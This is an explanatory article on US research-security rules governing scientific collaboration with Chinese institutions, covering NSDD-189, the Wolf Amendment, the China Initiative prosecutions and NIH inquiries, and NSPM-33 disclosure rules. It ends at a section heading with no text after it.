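# US research-security rules on scientific collaboration with Chinese institutions

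## Why the United States began to restrict research ties with China

"Research security" is the American government's term for measures that keep foreign governments from stealing, misusing or covertly steering publicly funded research. Since 2018 those measures have mostly concerned China. Federal prosecutors have charged scientists over Chinese ties, funding agencies have asked researchers to disclose foreign jobs and grants in far more detail, the Commerce and Defense Departments have put Chinese universities on lists, and agencies have started to forbid grant holders from working with listed institutions. These measures restricted a research system that American officials had built on the premise that open science made the country stronger, and they affected the largest scientific partnership the United States had with any country.

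### How the money reaches a laboratory

The federal research and development budget is roughly $200 billion a year, according to Higher Ed Dive, and universities do much of the basic science it funds. This arrangement dates to July 1945, when the engineer Vannevar Bush gave President Truman *Science: The Endless Frontier*, a report Roosevelt had requested. *OSTP Releases "Science: A New Golden Age"* (Cobb, 2026) traces the whole post-war compact between government and science to that report.

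Federal research funding in the United States comes from several agencies rather than a science ministry. The National Science Foundation (NSF), the National Institutes of Health, the Department of Energy, the Defense Department and NASA each run their own programmes. A researcher writes a proposal and her university submits it. Outside scientists usually score it, though White House officials have directed agencies to try alternatives to this peer review. The agency then picks the winners and makes each award to the university, which certifies that it will keep to the award's terms.

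Most research-security rules work through the terms of federal funding. The US government usually declines to fund a collaboration rather than outlawing it, and it can pursue a university that accepts funding and violates those terms. A false certification may bring triple damages under the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government, as the law firm Ropes & Gray warns in *US House Select Committee Releases Report on NASA's Research Security and Enforcement* (2026).

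Researchers normally publish their results. Publication lets other laboratories check a finding or build on it, and a researcher's next job depends on her papers. Agencies that pay for basic research also have a reason to favor publication, since they can rarely predict who will find a use for the work.

### Secret or open: the 1985 directive

The Reagan White House turned that habit into policy on 21 September 1985 with the *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*, better known as National Security Decision Directive 189 or NSDD-189. The directive defines fundamental research as basic and applied research in science and engineering whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly. It excludes proprietary work and industrial development, design and production.

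The directive grew out of a Cold War dispute over how the Soviet Union was obtaining American technology. In 1982 the Defense Department and the NSF sponsored a National Academy of Sciences study led by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University. Corson's panel concluded that much American technology had reached the Soviet Union, but that little of it had come through universities and open publication. The White House accepted this, but added that closer partnership between government, universities and industry might increase the transfer of technology over time.

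Under the directive, an agency must decide before it awards a grant whether the research needs to be classified. If it does, the standard secrecy procedures apply. If not, "no restrictions may be placed upon the conduct or reporting" of the research, except where a statute provides for them. An agency therefore cannot, on its own authority, call an unclassified project "sensitive" and demand to vet the papers.

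Academics were relieved, but *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, soon pointed to a loophole in the directive and its accompanying memorandum. The clearest loophole is the exception for statutes. A presidential directive binds agencies but not Congress, which can still write any restrictions it likes. The meaning of "conduct" is also in some doubt. A duty to disclose a foreign job leaves a scientist free to do and publish her work, but a ban on a particular co-author looks much more like a restriction on how she conducts it, and if so, it needs a statute.

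Export controls follow the same idea. American rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign national as an export even when it happens inside the United States. Such a release, called a "deemed export", can require a licence. The rules for dual-use technology, which has both civil and military uses, do not cover technology that arises from fundamental research if the researchers intend to publish it. The law firm Mayer Brown explains in *Fundamental Research, National Security, and the Quiet Shift Facing Universities* (2026) that researchers lose this exemption if they accept restrictions for proprietary or national-security reasons. A professor who lets a sponsor veto her paper may therefore need a licence to explain the work to a Chinese student.

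NSDD-189 remained in effect after the Soviet Union collapsed. According to COGR (2025), an association of research universities, the Defense Department reaffirmed the directive in guidance of August 2025 and presumes that all the basic research it funds, and any applied research it funds on a campus, is fundamental. Mayer Brown described the directive as current in March 2026.

### How China became the main partner

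On 31 January 1979, weeks after the two countries opened diplomatic relations, Jimmy Carter and Deng Xiaoping signed the US-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement. Carter's government wanted a counterweight to the Soviet Union, and China was at first the weaker scientific partner. Less than half of one per cent of college-age Chinese people attended college, according to *The U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement Is Not Yet Obsolete*, a defence of the agreement published by CSIS, a Washington think tank.

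The relationship changed as China spent more on research. Among countries that reported figures to the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, China rose from seventh in research spending in 1991 to second by 2021, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement* (2024). Far more students also went from China to the United States than the other way. In 2023, about 124,350 Chinese graduate students were studying in the United States, a quarter of all its foreign graduate students, while the reported number of American students in China was 469.

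Joint papers followed. In 2015 Chinese co-authors overtook British ones as American scientists' most frequent foreign partners, by CSIS's account. A raw ranking like this could simply reflect China's size, since a country that publishes more of everything will also publish more with Americans. Kitajima and Okamura (2023), in *Evolving landscape of US-China science collaboration*, used a measure that allows for this. They took publications from 1971 to 2020 in OpenAlex, an open index of scholarly work, which held about 24.4 million with an author at an American institution and 12.1 million with an author at a Chinese one. They then defined the distance between the two countries, in a given field and period, as

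$$D = 1 - \frac{|U \cap C|}{|U \cup C|}$$

where *U* is the set of American publications, *C* the set of Chinese ones, and a joint paper belongs to both. If each country published 100 papers and 10 of them were joint, the distance would be 1 − 10/190, or about 0.95. With 20 joint papers it would be about 0.89. If both countries merely doubled everything, it would not move at all. On this measure the two countries converged rapidly for decades, so joint work was growing faster than their combined output. More recently they have moved apart, a turn that several earlier studies date to around 2019, soon after the Justice Department opened its China Initiative against economic espionage.

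This count classified papers as American or Chinese by the author's institution, so a paper by two Chinese citizens at Stanford counted as American. Many of the rules, at least as written, also depend on a scientist's employer rather than her citizenship.

### The case for restriction

NSDD-189 was written with the Soviet Union in mind, which did not have tens of thousands of scientists working in American laboratories, as China does. Officials who want tighter rules argue that China therefore poses a different problem, even if no one steals secrets.

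The concern starts with military-civil fusion, China's national policy of joining civilian research and industry to the needs of its armed forces. Congressional reports, as summarised by Mayer Brown, describe joint institutes, talent programmes and university partnerships as ways that American-funded know-how reaches that system. Seven Chinese universities with long ties to the arms industry are known as the "Seven Sons of National Defence", and SASTIND, the state agency for the defence industry, helps to run others. An American physicist who works with a colleague at one of these universities may be helping a supplier of the People's Liberation Army, even if neither has weapons in mind.

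Another concern was recruitment through Chinese talent programmes, which offer scientists abroad money, laboratories or titles in return for work in China. Universities everywhere recruit each other's staff, and such an offer is not improper in itself, but failing to disclose the work is a problem. Agencies decide on grants partly by asking how much time applicants have and who else is paying them, so leaving a second job in China off the form distorts the decision. The job may also give a foreign employer a claim on work that American taxpayers funded. In an August 2025 bulletin summarised by COGR, US counterintelligence officials listed talent programmes and undisclosed affiliations among the risks to universities, along with cyber intrusions and pressure on students to gather information.

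Classification does little to address this, because it sorts projects by subject, regardless of who employs the collaborators. The choice of partner matters even when the results are published, because a paper leaves out most of what the researchers learned. Unlike a reader, a co-author also learns which runs failed, what settings the apparatus needed, and what the team has a hunch to try next.

One case, still an allegation, shows what worries Congress. In February 2026 two Republican chairmen, John Moolenaar of the House Select Committee on China and Chuck Grassley of the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to NASA and the FBI about a Stanford professor. According to Mayer Brown's summary, the professor had allegedly done NASA-funded research with a scientist at the University of Science and Technology of China while holding a post at HPSTAR, a high-pressure physics centre. HPSTAR belongs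 to the Chinese Academy of Engineering Physics, which develops China's nuclear weapons. Both institutions are on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's register of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive controlled American goods and technology. The professor acknowledged Department of Energy support in about 58 co-authored papers, 31 of them with HPSTAR. The chairmen object that American agencies spent years funding work shared with part of a weapons complex, whether or not anyone passed on secrets.

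It is much harder to say how common such cases are. Moolenaar's committee counted roughly 1,400 publications between June 2023 and June 2025 that acknowledged both Defense Department money and Chinese collaborators, more than 700 of them involving bodies tied to China's defence research and industry. COGR, whose members are the universities under criticism, notes concerns about the accuracy of the data. A count of papers also cannot show what the Chinese side learned beyond what it would have read in the journal a few months later, or what the American side learned in return. On the American side, CSIS argues forcefully that Chinese science is now good enough that Americans who stay away lose both the results and their view of what Chinese laboratories are doing. Much of the disagreement over research security is about how much unwritten know-how passes between co-authors and in which direction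 it mostly goes.

### The Wolf Amendment

Congress had restricted some scientific ties with China well before 2018. In April 2011 it passed a bill to fund the government for the rest of the year, with a clause about China added by Frank Wolf, a Virginia Republican. Wolf chaired the House subcommittee that controlled the budgets of NASA and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). His clause barred both from spending money on any policy, programme or contract that involved working "bilaterally in any way" with the Chinese state or with companies under Chinese ownership. It also barred the use of funds to host Chinese visitors at NASA facilities (Aerospace Corporation, 2025). An exception covers activities that the agency certifies, after consulting the FBI, as carrying no risk of transferring technology or data (Secure World Foundation, *10 Years of the Wolf Amendment*).

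Wolf (2011) explained his reasons to a House hearing that November. He argued that the Chinese army led China's space programme, and said he had learned from the press that NASA's administrator was about to spend a week in China discussing cooperation with it. He was also annoyed that John Holdren, the director of OSTP, had spent 21 days in China over three trips in one year. A committee report on the following year's bill, which The Washington Times (2011) quoted, called Chinese firms "unsuitable partners" for American space and science, citing attempts to obtain information from agencies and companies.

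The clause met resistance within a month. On 4 May 2011 Wolf's subcommittee questioned Holdren for nearly three hours, much of it about what the clause meant, and days later Holdren met his Chinese counterparts anyway, as Physics Today reported in *Holdren at odds with lawmaker over science policy contacts with China*. The Justice Department questioned the clause's constitutionality in a memorandum. In October the Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, rejected that defence and found that OSTP had spent money Congress had forbidden it to spend.

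Wolf called his provision "clear, unambiguous and noncontroversial". It passed both houses with votes from both parties, but as part of a bill to keep the government running, so the votes are weak evidence of what members thought of the clause on China. Congress has renewed the ban in later spending laws, most recently in January 2026 for fiscal year 2026, according to Northwestern University's *NASA Compliance Updates*.

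The Wolf Amendment's reach has also grown without a change in its text. The statute names China and Chinese-owned companies, and NASA applies the restriction to universities as a condition of its grants. In February 2021, NASA added a line to its guidebook for applicants that defines "China" to include Chinese universities. The law firm Ropes & Gray notes that the law's wording does not directly support this reading.

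Northwestern tells its staff that a NASA-funded paper is bilateral, and therefore forbidden, if all its authors come from American and Chinese institutions. If the paper also has an author from a third country, it generally counts as multilateral and the ban does not apply. A Chinese citizen enrolled at Northwestern may work on a NASA project, but an American citizen with a faculty post in China may not.

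Researchers can easily evade these limits or cross them by accident. In May 2026 Moolenaar's committee complained of "multilateral" papers that were bilateral in substance. Ropes & Gray raises the opposite case, in which a postdoctoral researcher does all the work in the United States, takes a job in China before the paper appears, and lists both affiliations. The paper looks like a violation but arguably isn't one.

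### The science agreement, narrowed

The 1979 agreement survived all this in reduced form. The Congressional Research Service estimates that agencies of the two governments have signed about 30 protocols and 40 sub-agreements under it, in fields from agriculture to nuclear safety. Supporters point to shared influenza surveillance and to a long joint study that helped prevent millions of birth defects. Critics reply that China has withheld flu strains needed for vaccines. They also say that US patent officials in 2017 identified more than 400 Chinese patents that came from projects under the agreement and brought the United States no commercial benefit.

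The US-China science and technology cooperation agreement was due to expire in August 2023, but six-month extensions kept it in force until it lapsed a year later. On 13 December 2024 the State Department announced a five-year renewal, which VOA reported would run from 27 August 2024. The new version covers only basic research and excludes critical and emerging technologies (McKenzie, 2024, *US and China Narrow Scope of S&T Cooperation Agreement*). Moolenaar condemned the renewal as an attempt to constrain the incoming Trump administration.

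The revised US-China science and technology agreement, published in April 2025, now applies only to work between the two governments, according to CSIS. It also has an annex on data sharing and a clause against detaining visiting researchers or banning them from leaving the country. American professors never needed the agreement to work with Chinese colleagues, but Chinese officials had read the old text as support for scientific ties of every kind. CSIS could not yet tell whether the narrower text would make them more wary of such ties. All work under the agreement remains subject to each country's laws, so it does not exempt anyone from domestic rules.

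### The instruments that followed

- August 2018: Congress passes Section 1286 of the yearly defence law, the basis for the Defense Department's list of risky foreign institutions, which joins the older Entity List.
- November 2018 to February 2022: the Justice Department runs the China Initiative.
- January 2021: President Trump signs NSPM-33, a memorandum on disclosure and security in federally funded research.
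- August 2022: the CHIPS and Science Act writes several research-security duties into law.
- 14 May 2026: Moolenaar and Senator Jim Banks introduce the SIRA Act, a bill to bar federally funded researchers from working with listed entities.
- 29 May 2026: the White House budget office and more than 40 agencies propose extending existing China limits to all federal assistance, according to Debevoise & Plimpton's *OMB Proposes Significant Changes to Federal Grant Administration* (2026).
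- July 2026: the NSF moves from case-by-case approval to a full ban on work with listed institutions, as Quaggin (2026) reports in *US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged Chinese institutions*.
- August 2026: the Defense Department orders 30 American universities to investigate their own ties, according to AIP's *The Week of August 24, 2026* (2026).
- September 2026: Congress blocks the budget office's proposal through 11 December 2026, according to AIBS's *Ask Congress to Extend the Block on the Proposed OMB Grants Rule*, a campaign page against the rule.

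## Criminal prosecution under the China Initiative

On 1 November 2018 Jeff Sessions, President Trump's attorney general, announced the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme against Chinese economic espionage. *Criminalizing China*, a critique of the programme by the law professor Margaret Lewis, opens with his speech, in which he said "Enough is enough." Sessions set ten goals, which federal prosecutors around the country pursued under existing laws.

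The Department of Justice (2021) listed the initiative's goals on its website, ranging from trade-secret theft to bribery by Chinese companies and the security of 5G networks. Two goals concerned universities: to warn colleges about Chinese influence on campus, and to develop a strategy for "non-traditional collectors", the department's term for researchers and others whom Beijing co-opts into passing on technology. Eileen Guo, who investigated the programme for the magazine MIT Technology Review, noted in an interview with Kuo (2021), *Inside the DOJ’s China Initiative with the MIT Technology Review*, that under this second goal officials were asked to develop a plan, not to start charging professors.

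The Justice Department's National Security Division ran the Initiative, with a steering committee that included the FBI and five US attorneys, the chief federal prosecutors of their districts. Nobody defined what counted as a "China Initiative case", which later made the programme's record very hard to judge.

### Which crimes prosecutors could charge

The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 was the obvious law for prosecuting China Initiative cases. It covers theft of trade secrets and the more serious crime of economic espionage, which requires a link to a foreign government or its agents. Both offences require a trade secret, and academic scientists have few. Kim (2021) reviewed the cases brought under the Act between 1996 and 2020 for *Racial Disparities in Economic Espionage Act Prosecutions*, a study with the Committee of 100, a Chinese American civic group. Only 3 per cent of the cases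 alleged theft from academic or government research institutions.

Prosecutors who suspected a professor therefore mostly used other laws. Wire fraud is the use of an interstate e-mail or payment in a scheme to get money or property by deceit. The false-statements law makes it a crime to knowingly lie to the federal government about something that matters to an agency's decision. Some scientists had also left Chinese income off their tax returns. Others, mostly visiting researchers, faced visa-fraud charges for hiding ties to the Chinese military.

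Prosecutors argued that a scientist who concealed a Chinese post from a funding agency had obtained the agency's money by deception, though none of these laws forbids taking a job in China. Because universities submit grant applications and invoices electronically, each submission could become a separate count.

### The case of Anming Hu

Anming Hu, a nanotechnology researcher and naturalised Canadian born in China, joined the University of Tennessee, Knoxville in 2013. He also had a part-time professorship at Beijing University of Technology. One contract required him to work there at least two months a year and paid about $4,700 a month, depending on how much he worked.

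Hu came to the FBI's attention in 2018, when agent Kujtim Sadiku searched for him online, ran some Chinese pages through a translation tool and concluded that he belonged to the Thousand Talents programme, China's best-known scheme for recruiting scientists abroad. Sadiku interviewed him that April. Hu denied being a member and Sadiku believed him, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Tennessee in *United States of America v. Anming Hu* (2021). The investigation continued. The FBI also asked Hu to spy for the United States and watched him for two years after he refused, according to Times Higher Education's *China spying case ends as US judge acquits Anming Hu*.

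Hu had mentioned his NASA grants in the interview. Sadiku knew nothing about such grants and had to read up on them. Hu's grants led to the eventual charges, because the Wolf Amendment bars NASA from funding bilateral work with China. Lee Gibson, a criminal investigator from NASA's inspector general, joined the case.

Hu had two relevant awards, one of $60,000 through NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and one of $50,000 from its Marshall Space Flight Center. By the time the agreement for the second award was ready in 2018, Jean Mercer, the university official who had to sign it, had heard that there might be a problem with Hu. She had the university's lawyers ask federal agents whether she should sign, and the agents said she should. The e-mail that carried the signed agreement to NASA on 12 November 2018 was the basis for the second count of wire fraud.

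A grand jury indicted Hu in February 2020 on three counts of wire fraud and three of causing false statements. The university had promised NASA that it would comply with the China restriction, and every year Hu stated on a university form that no other organisation employed him. The grand jury reasoned that the university had therefore unknowingly given NASA a false assurance, and that NASA had paid. The false-statement counts concerned three invoices, the largest for $11,202.74, on which university accountants had certified that the spending met the terms of the award.

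According to CSET's *Professor acquittal is China Initiative out of control*, Hu was the twelfth professor of Chinese descent charged under the Initiative and the first to stand trial. In June 2021 the jury deliberated over three days and deadlocked. Prosecutors said they would retry him, but on 9 September Judge Thomas Varlan acquitted him on every count. A judge can do this only if no rational jury could convict on the evidence.

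The first of Varlan's two reasons for rejecting the fraud charges was that deceiving someone is not always defrauding them. He cited a federal appeals court's example, in which a man who wants change for a dollar gets his neighbour to hurry over by telling her that his child is ill. He has defrauded her only if the dollar he gives her for her four quarters is counterfeit. NASA was like a neighbour who received a real dollar, and Gibson himself testified that the agency "got what they thought they had bargained for". The prosecutors reasonably replied that NASA had bargained for a researcher who would not put it in breach of the law, but Varlan held that Hu's second job changed neither the price nor the quality of the research.

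This first reason would probably fail today in a case like Hu's. In *Kousisis v. United States* (May 2025), the Supreme Court upheld the wire-fraud convictions of a painting contractor who had done the work but lied about using a disadvantaged business as a supplier. The justices held that a lie that matters to the buyer and induces payment can be fraud, even when the liar does not mean to cause financial loss.

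That ruling does not affect Varlan's second reason. Fraud requires intent, and the prosecutors had not shown that Hu knew his post in Beijing disqualified him. The NASA contracts mentioned China and companies incorporated under Chinese law, but not universities. NASA had told its grant officers in a circular that the restriction also covered Chinese universities, but nobody proved that Hu had seen the circular. His own university had given him the opposite impression. Its standard letter to NASA cited NSDD-189 and stated that the restriction did not apply to faculty from non-Chinese institutions who were doing fundamental research.

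The prosecution's best evidence was e-mails from January 2016 in which a Jet Propulsion Laboratory scientist told Hu to keep Chinese facilities out of a proposal. Varlan accepted that a jury might infer from them that Hu knew he could not do NASA research with a Chinese university. But there was no evidence that he had done so. Hu had also offered a letter about his "long-term collaboration" with a laboratory in Hefei for the same NASA proposal, which suggests he was not concealing his Chinese ties from NASA. Some papers in his annual reports to the university named both of his employers. Gibson had not read those reports, and Sadiku had not read all of them.

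After Hu was acquitted, a Justice Department spokesman told Axios that the department was "disappointed with the result" (*Chinese researcher accused of spying under China Initiative acquitted of charges*, 2021). The university, which had suspended and then dismissed Hu, took him back in February 2022.

### Gang Chen, Franklin Tao and Charles Lieber

A grand jury indicted Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at MIT, in January 2021, alleging that he had hidden Chinese contracts, appointments and awards from the Department of Energy. Part of the dispute concerned $25 million from a university in Shenzhen, which MIT's president said came under an agreement with MIT, not with Chen. MIT paid for his defence. In January 2022 prosecutors dropped the case before trial, admitting that they could no longer meet their burden of proof, as the law firm Dechert recounts in *Department of Justice “China Initiative”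 Dead in Name, Alive in Substance*. Chen told the NPR reporter Feng (2024) that he could never go back to being the person he was.

Feng "Franklin" Tao, a chemist at the University of Kansas, accepted a Changjiang Scholar award, a prestigious Chinese professorship, at Fuzhou University without telling Kansas. He bought himself out of teaching for the spring of 2019 and spent most of the first eight months of that year in Fuzhou, where he prepared a laboratory, applied for Chinese funding and recruited students, according to the trial judge's order in FindLaw's *United States of America v. Feng Tao*. In April 2022 a jury convicted him of three counts of wire fraud and one false statement. The judge threw out the fraud convictions that September, finding no evidence that Tao had deprived federal funding agencies of money or property, and in January 2023 sentenced him to time served on the remaining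 count. In July 2024 a federal appeals court reversed that conviction too, holding that prosecutors had not shown that his omission on a university form could have influenced any federal funding decision.

Tao deceived his employer about where he was spending his time. Most universities would consider that grounds for dismissal, but it was not a federal crime because prosecutors could not connect the lie to a decision about federal funding.

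Charles Lieber, who chaired Harvard's chemistry department and has no Chinese ancestry, is the only one of the four defendants with a conviction. Prosecutors charged him with lying to federal investigators about his part in the Thousand Talents programme, and later added tax offences over income from Wuhan University of Technology. A jury convicted him on all six counts in December 2021. On 26 April 2023 a judge sentenced him to the two days he had already spent in jail, six months of house arrest and a $50,000 fine. He has since taken a post at Tsinghua University's graduate school in Shenzhen. The China Project's *TikTok is the focus of U.S. lawmakers* called his prosecution "a case of economic espionage", but prosecutors never charged him with that offence. His case was easier to prove than the others because it rested on his direct answers to investigators and his tax returns. Prosecutors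 did not have to show how a university form had affected an agency's decisions.

### Counting the cases

The Justice Department published examples rather than totals. Lewis counts 39 examples in its information sheet of March 2020. The online version of November 2021 was closer to publicity than to a register of cases. It is a long list of press summaries about very different defendants: the Chinese intelligence officer Xu Yanjun, convicted that month of trying to steal trade secrets; four Chinese soldiers charged with hacking the credit agency Equifax; the finance chief of Huawei; a man who exported atomic clocks to Hong Kong; and about a dozen academics. The division in charge of the Initiative referred questions about the web page to the department's press office, according to the Department of Justice's *Follow-up on DOJ/OPA China Initiative Investigations* (2021).

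MIT Technology Review tried to compile the missing list of China Initiative cases. Its reporter Jess Aloe told Kuo that she started with the press releases on the department's page, found the matching court files, and added cases that officials had linked to the Initiative elsewhere. The list, published in December 2021, included 77 cases and more than 150 defendants. Nearly 90 per cent of the defendants were of Chinese heritage, and about a quarter had been convicted.

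The low conviction figure is hard to compare with the rate of about 90 per cent in federal white-collar cases, as Kuo did, because many of the Initiative's defendants, such as the Equifax hackers, live in China and will never appear in an American court. Other cases were still open. The 23 cases that the magazine classed as "research integrity", mostly failures to disclose, are a better guide to the academic prosecutions. Seven of them had already ended in dismissal or acquittal. Several professors had pleaded guilty, often to tax offences or false statements after investigators had initially suspected something worse.

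Two days after the magazine sent its questions to the Justice Department, officials revised the web page. They removed 17 cases with 39 defendants and added two cases with five defendants. The deleted cases included Hu's and that of a man who had financed turtle smuggling from New York to Hong Kong. A former senior official struggled to explain the turtle case when Guo read it through with him on the phone. The department told the reporters that it updates such pages routinely.

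Bloomberg News counted only the 50 indictments listed on the Justice Department's page in December 2021. About a fifth concerned economic espionage, and only three alleged that someone had handed secrets to Chinese agents. The largest group, 38 per cent, charged academics with fraud for concealing ties to Chinese institutions, and none of those academics was accused of spying.

Kim studied all 276 people charged under the Economic Espionage Act over 24 years, including those in cases unrelated to China. He excluded the grant-fraud cases that made the Initiative notorious. Of the defendants in his sample, 38 per cent were of Chinese descent. The share was 16 per cent before 2009 and more than half afterwards, so the big increase came under President Obama, well before the Initiative.

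Kim's figures also differ from the department's. The Department of Justice (2020) stated that about 80 per cent of its economic espionage prosecutions alleged a benefit to the Chinese state, and that around 60 per cent of trade-secret cases had "at least some nexus to China". Both figures were still on the page sixteen months later. Kim found that 46 per cent of defendants were accused of stealing for someone in China and 42 per cent for someone in America. These findings can all be true, because the department gave no period for its figures, a "nexus" to China is a looser criterion than a beneficiary there, and only 31 of Kim's 276 defendants were charged with economic espionage, the offence the 80 per cent refers to.

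The magazine's figure for Chinese heritage may be somewhat too high, because the magazine started from press releases. In Kim's sample, the department issued press releases for 83 per cent of defendants with Chinese names and 51 per cent of those with Western names. If the same pattern held for the Initiative's cases, a rough correction would lower the share from nearly 90 per cent to a little over 80. That would still be a large majority, partly because the programme was designed to look for ties to China.

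### The NIH inquiries

Many more scientists lost their careers without being charged with a crime. In 2018 the National Institutes of Health, which funds most federally supported medical research, began writing to universities and hospitals about scientists who it thought had concealed foreign jobs or grants. The first cases to become public, in 2019, concerned researchers at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston. The accusations included giving people in China confidential grant applications that the researchers had received as peer reviewers.

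NIH sent these letters to the employer, because the employer holds the grant. The university then had to investigate its own scientist and report back, knowing that NIH could suspend the scientist's funding or examine the university's other funding more closely. No judge or jury was involved, and nobody had to prove intent. The decision to fire a scientist formally belonged to the university, not NIH. Institutions could face claims too. In December 2019, the Van Andel Research Institute in Michigan agreed to pay $5.5 million to settle claims that it had failed to disclose Chinese grants to two of its researchers.

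NIH received 651 allegations, according to *China Initiative Still Haunted*, a data project on biomedical research. By October 2021 it had contacted institutions about 226 scientists, Aloe told Kuo. In March 2023 the journal Science published the fullest account of what happened to them. By then NIH had contacted institutions about 246 scientists, of whom 103 had lost their jobs. NIH had barred about another fifth from applying for new grants for up to four years. About 81 per cent of the scientists identified as Asian, and 91 per cent of the collaborations under scrutiny were with China.

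These totals do not show how many of the scientists had done something seriously wrong, though some surely had. In May 2021 a judge sentenced a rheumatology professor at Ohio State, who had pleaded guilty to making false statements as part of a research fraud, to 37 months in prison and ordered him to repay NIH more than $3.4 million. But NIH put much the same pressure on a scientist with a secret laboratory as on one who had forgotten to list an honorary title. "I just think it's a shakedown," an adviser to as many as ten targeted researchers told the Los Angeles Times, adding that nearly all of them had been fired or pushed to leave (*Why Trump’s anti-spy ‘China Initiative’ is unraveling*, 2021).

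If Hu and Tao had faced only an NIH letter, the evidence that led to their acquittals might never have come out. Jane Ying Wu, a Northwestern University neuroscientist whom NIH had investigated but prosecutors never charged, took her own life in July 2024.

### The argument over the programme

John Demers, who led the National Security Division until 2021, described China's method as robbing American companies of their technology, replicating it and then replacing them in the market. On this account, the government was responding to a foreign state's campaign, so a coordinated response made sense. Christopher Wray, the FBI's director, said that Chinese theft of technology "isn't a rumor or a baseless accusation", in remarks reproduced by the USC U.S.-China Institute. Several convictions support his claim. Those convicted include Xu, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, and a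 couple who worked at a children's hospital in Ohio and went to prison for conspiring to steal research on childhood diseases and sell it in China.

These cases are good evidence that theft happens, and prosecutors did not need a new theory of grant fraud to bring them. Supporters of the academic cases instead justified them largely as a deterrent. Andrew Lelling, the US attorney whose Massachusetts office charged both Chen and Lieber, told Guo's team that a guilty plea to a tax offence or a false statement still counted as a success. He had earlier welcomed the effect of the NIH letters, saying in a remark Kim quotes that it was good to have "a little bit of fear out there" so that people would grasp the size of the problem.

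Judy Chu, a California Democrat and critic of the initiative, told a congressional roundtable in 2021 that most investigations begin with a crime, while this one "starts with a suspect", AIP reported. Hu's case closely fits her description. The FBI began with a supposed spy, found no spying, and kept investigating until it had a disputed form. Supporters could argue that counterintelligence has to start with suspects, since a successful theft may leave no trace. That is a reason to open an inquiry, but it doesn't explain why agents who no longer believed the original suspicion should keep looking for another offence.

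The search appears to have been wide, judging by the FBI's own numbers. In February 2020, Wray cited about a thousand investigations into attempted Chinese theft of technology. In June, he cited more than 2,000 that linked back to the Chinese government. Lewis treats this as a marked increase, although the second category is broader than the first. At one point the FBI boasted of opening a new China-related case every ten hours, or nearly 900 a year. Few such inquiries become public, so nobody outside the government can say how many of the people investigated had done nothing wrong.

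It is harder to tell whether the programme was racially biased. A high share of Chinese defendants is weak evidence of bias, because a Chinese agency looking for help will often turn to people who speak Chinese and have colleagues in China. Kim's comparison of outcomes is stronger evidence. Among defendants with Asian names whose cases had finished, 26 per cent were never convicted or were convicted only of offences such as lying to investigators, compared with 11 per cent of those with Western names. The two rates would probably be closer if prosecutors had demanded equally strong evidence in both groups.

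Kim's description of these defendants as possibly "falsely accused" goes somewhat too far, and he concedes that prosecutors drop charges for reasons other than innocence. Kim, who inferred ancestry from names, also found that convicted defendants of Chinese descent received an average of 27 months in prison, against 12 for those with Western names, but he could not control for the value of what they had stolen. The failure rates were somewhat higher under Trump than before, though the difference was generally not statistically significant. His data are better evidence of a long-standing disparity in espionage cases than of any claim about the Initiative.

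Lewis argues that once "China" ties the cases together, suspicion attaches to anyone with a Chinese connection, whatever that person's motives. Her objection does not depend on any agent having been prejudiced. The visa cases are a good example. In July 2021 the department dropped charges against five Chinese researchers accused of hiding military ties. By then, the Los Angeles Times reported, FBI analysts had advised internally that belonging to the Chinese army's civilian service was an unreliable sign that someone was concealing a military role, and an even weaker sign of technology transfer.

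### How the Initiative ended

Matthew Olsen took over the National Security Division in the autumn of 2021 and soon began a review of the Initiative. On 23 February 2022, in a speech at George Mason University published as *Countering Nation-State Threats* (Olsen, 2022), he announced that it was "not the right approach". He gave three main reasons. Civil rights groups had told him that the programme fed intolerance when hate crimes against Asian Americans were rising, and universities had said that the grant-fraud cases were frightening scientists away. He also wanted one strategy for all hostile states, because Russia, Iran and North Korea posed similar threats.

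Olsen believed that "genuine national security concerns" had driven the cases, and he did not concede that they had been biased. But he said that grouping them under one label had created a "harmful perception" that the department held people with Chinese ties to a different standard. He kept most of the work, and the department would continue to prosecute espionage, hacking, export violations and the harassment of Chinese dissidents in America. He promised to be "relentless" in defending the country from China.

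The main change was in how the department would handle academics. Olsen's division would now supervise these cases from Washington. Before anyone brought charges, it would weigh the evidence that the scientist had meant to deceive, whether the omission was material, and whether the case had any connection to national or economic security. Prosecutors had failed to prove intent in Hu's case and would later fail to prove materiality in Tao's. A scientist who voluntarily corrected an old form and settled the matter with the funding agency would have a good argument against prosecution. The Heritage Foundation (2022), a conservative think tank, described the new policy as a move to civil penalties, but Olsen had kept criminal charges as an option.

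Pending cases went ahead, and Tao's trial began the month after the speech. Because the tests were internal policy, a later administration could drop them without asking Congress. Some Republicans in Congress have sought to revive the Initiative by name, but an administration could return to prosecuting academics without doing so. Since January 2025 federal agents have again searched the homes of Chinese academics and stopped them at the border, and prosecutors have charged several researchers with smuggling biological material. One of them, Youhuang Xiang of Indiana University, spent four months in detention over samples of *E. coli* before he reached a plea deal in April 2026 and was then ordered deported to China. His colleagues say he obtained the samples in a way that is routine in biology.

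## Disclosure and certification under NSPM-33 and the CHIPS and Science Act

The cases against Anming Hu and Franklin Tao depended partly on university paperwork. Before either man went to trial, the White House had ordered the funding agencies to standardise their questions about applicants' foreign ties and to punish applicants who omitted information.

President Trump signed NSPM-33 on 14 January 2021, six days before he left office. The White House fact sheet *President Trump Takes Bold Action to Strengthen the Security and Integrity* (2021) promised stronger and more uniform disclosure from people with significant influence over federal research. COGR's *Summary of NSTC Guidance for Implementing National Security Presidential Memorandum 33* lists five tasks for agency heads: establish disclosure rules, adopt permanent digital identifiers for researchers, set the consequences for violations,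 share information about violators where the law allows, and write standards for universities' security programmes.

White House guidance issued in January 2022 and July 2024 set out the details of NSPM-33. Meanwhile, Congress passed its own requirements. Section 223 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2021 requires applicants to every federal research agency to disclose their funding sources, and the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022 added requirements for training, certification and annual reports.

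### The forms

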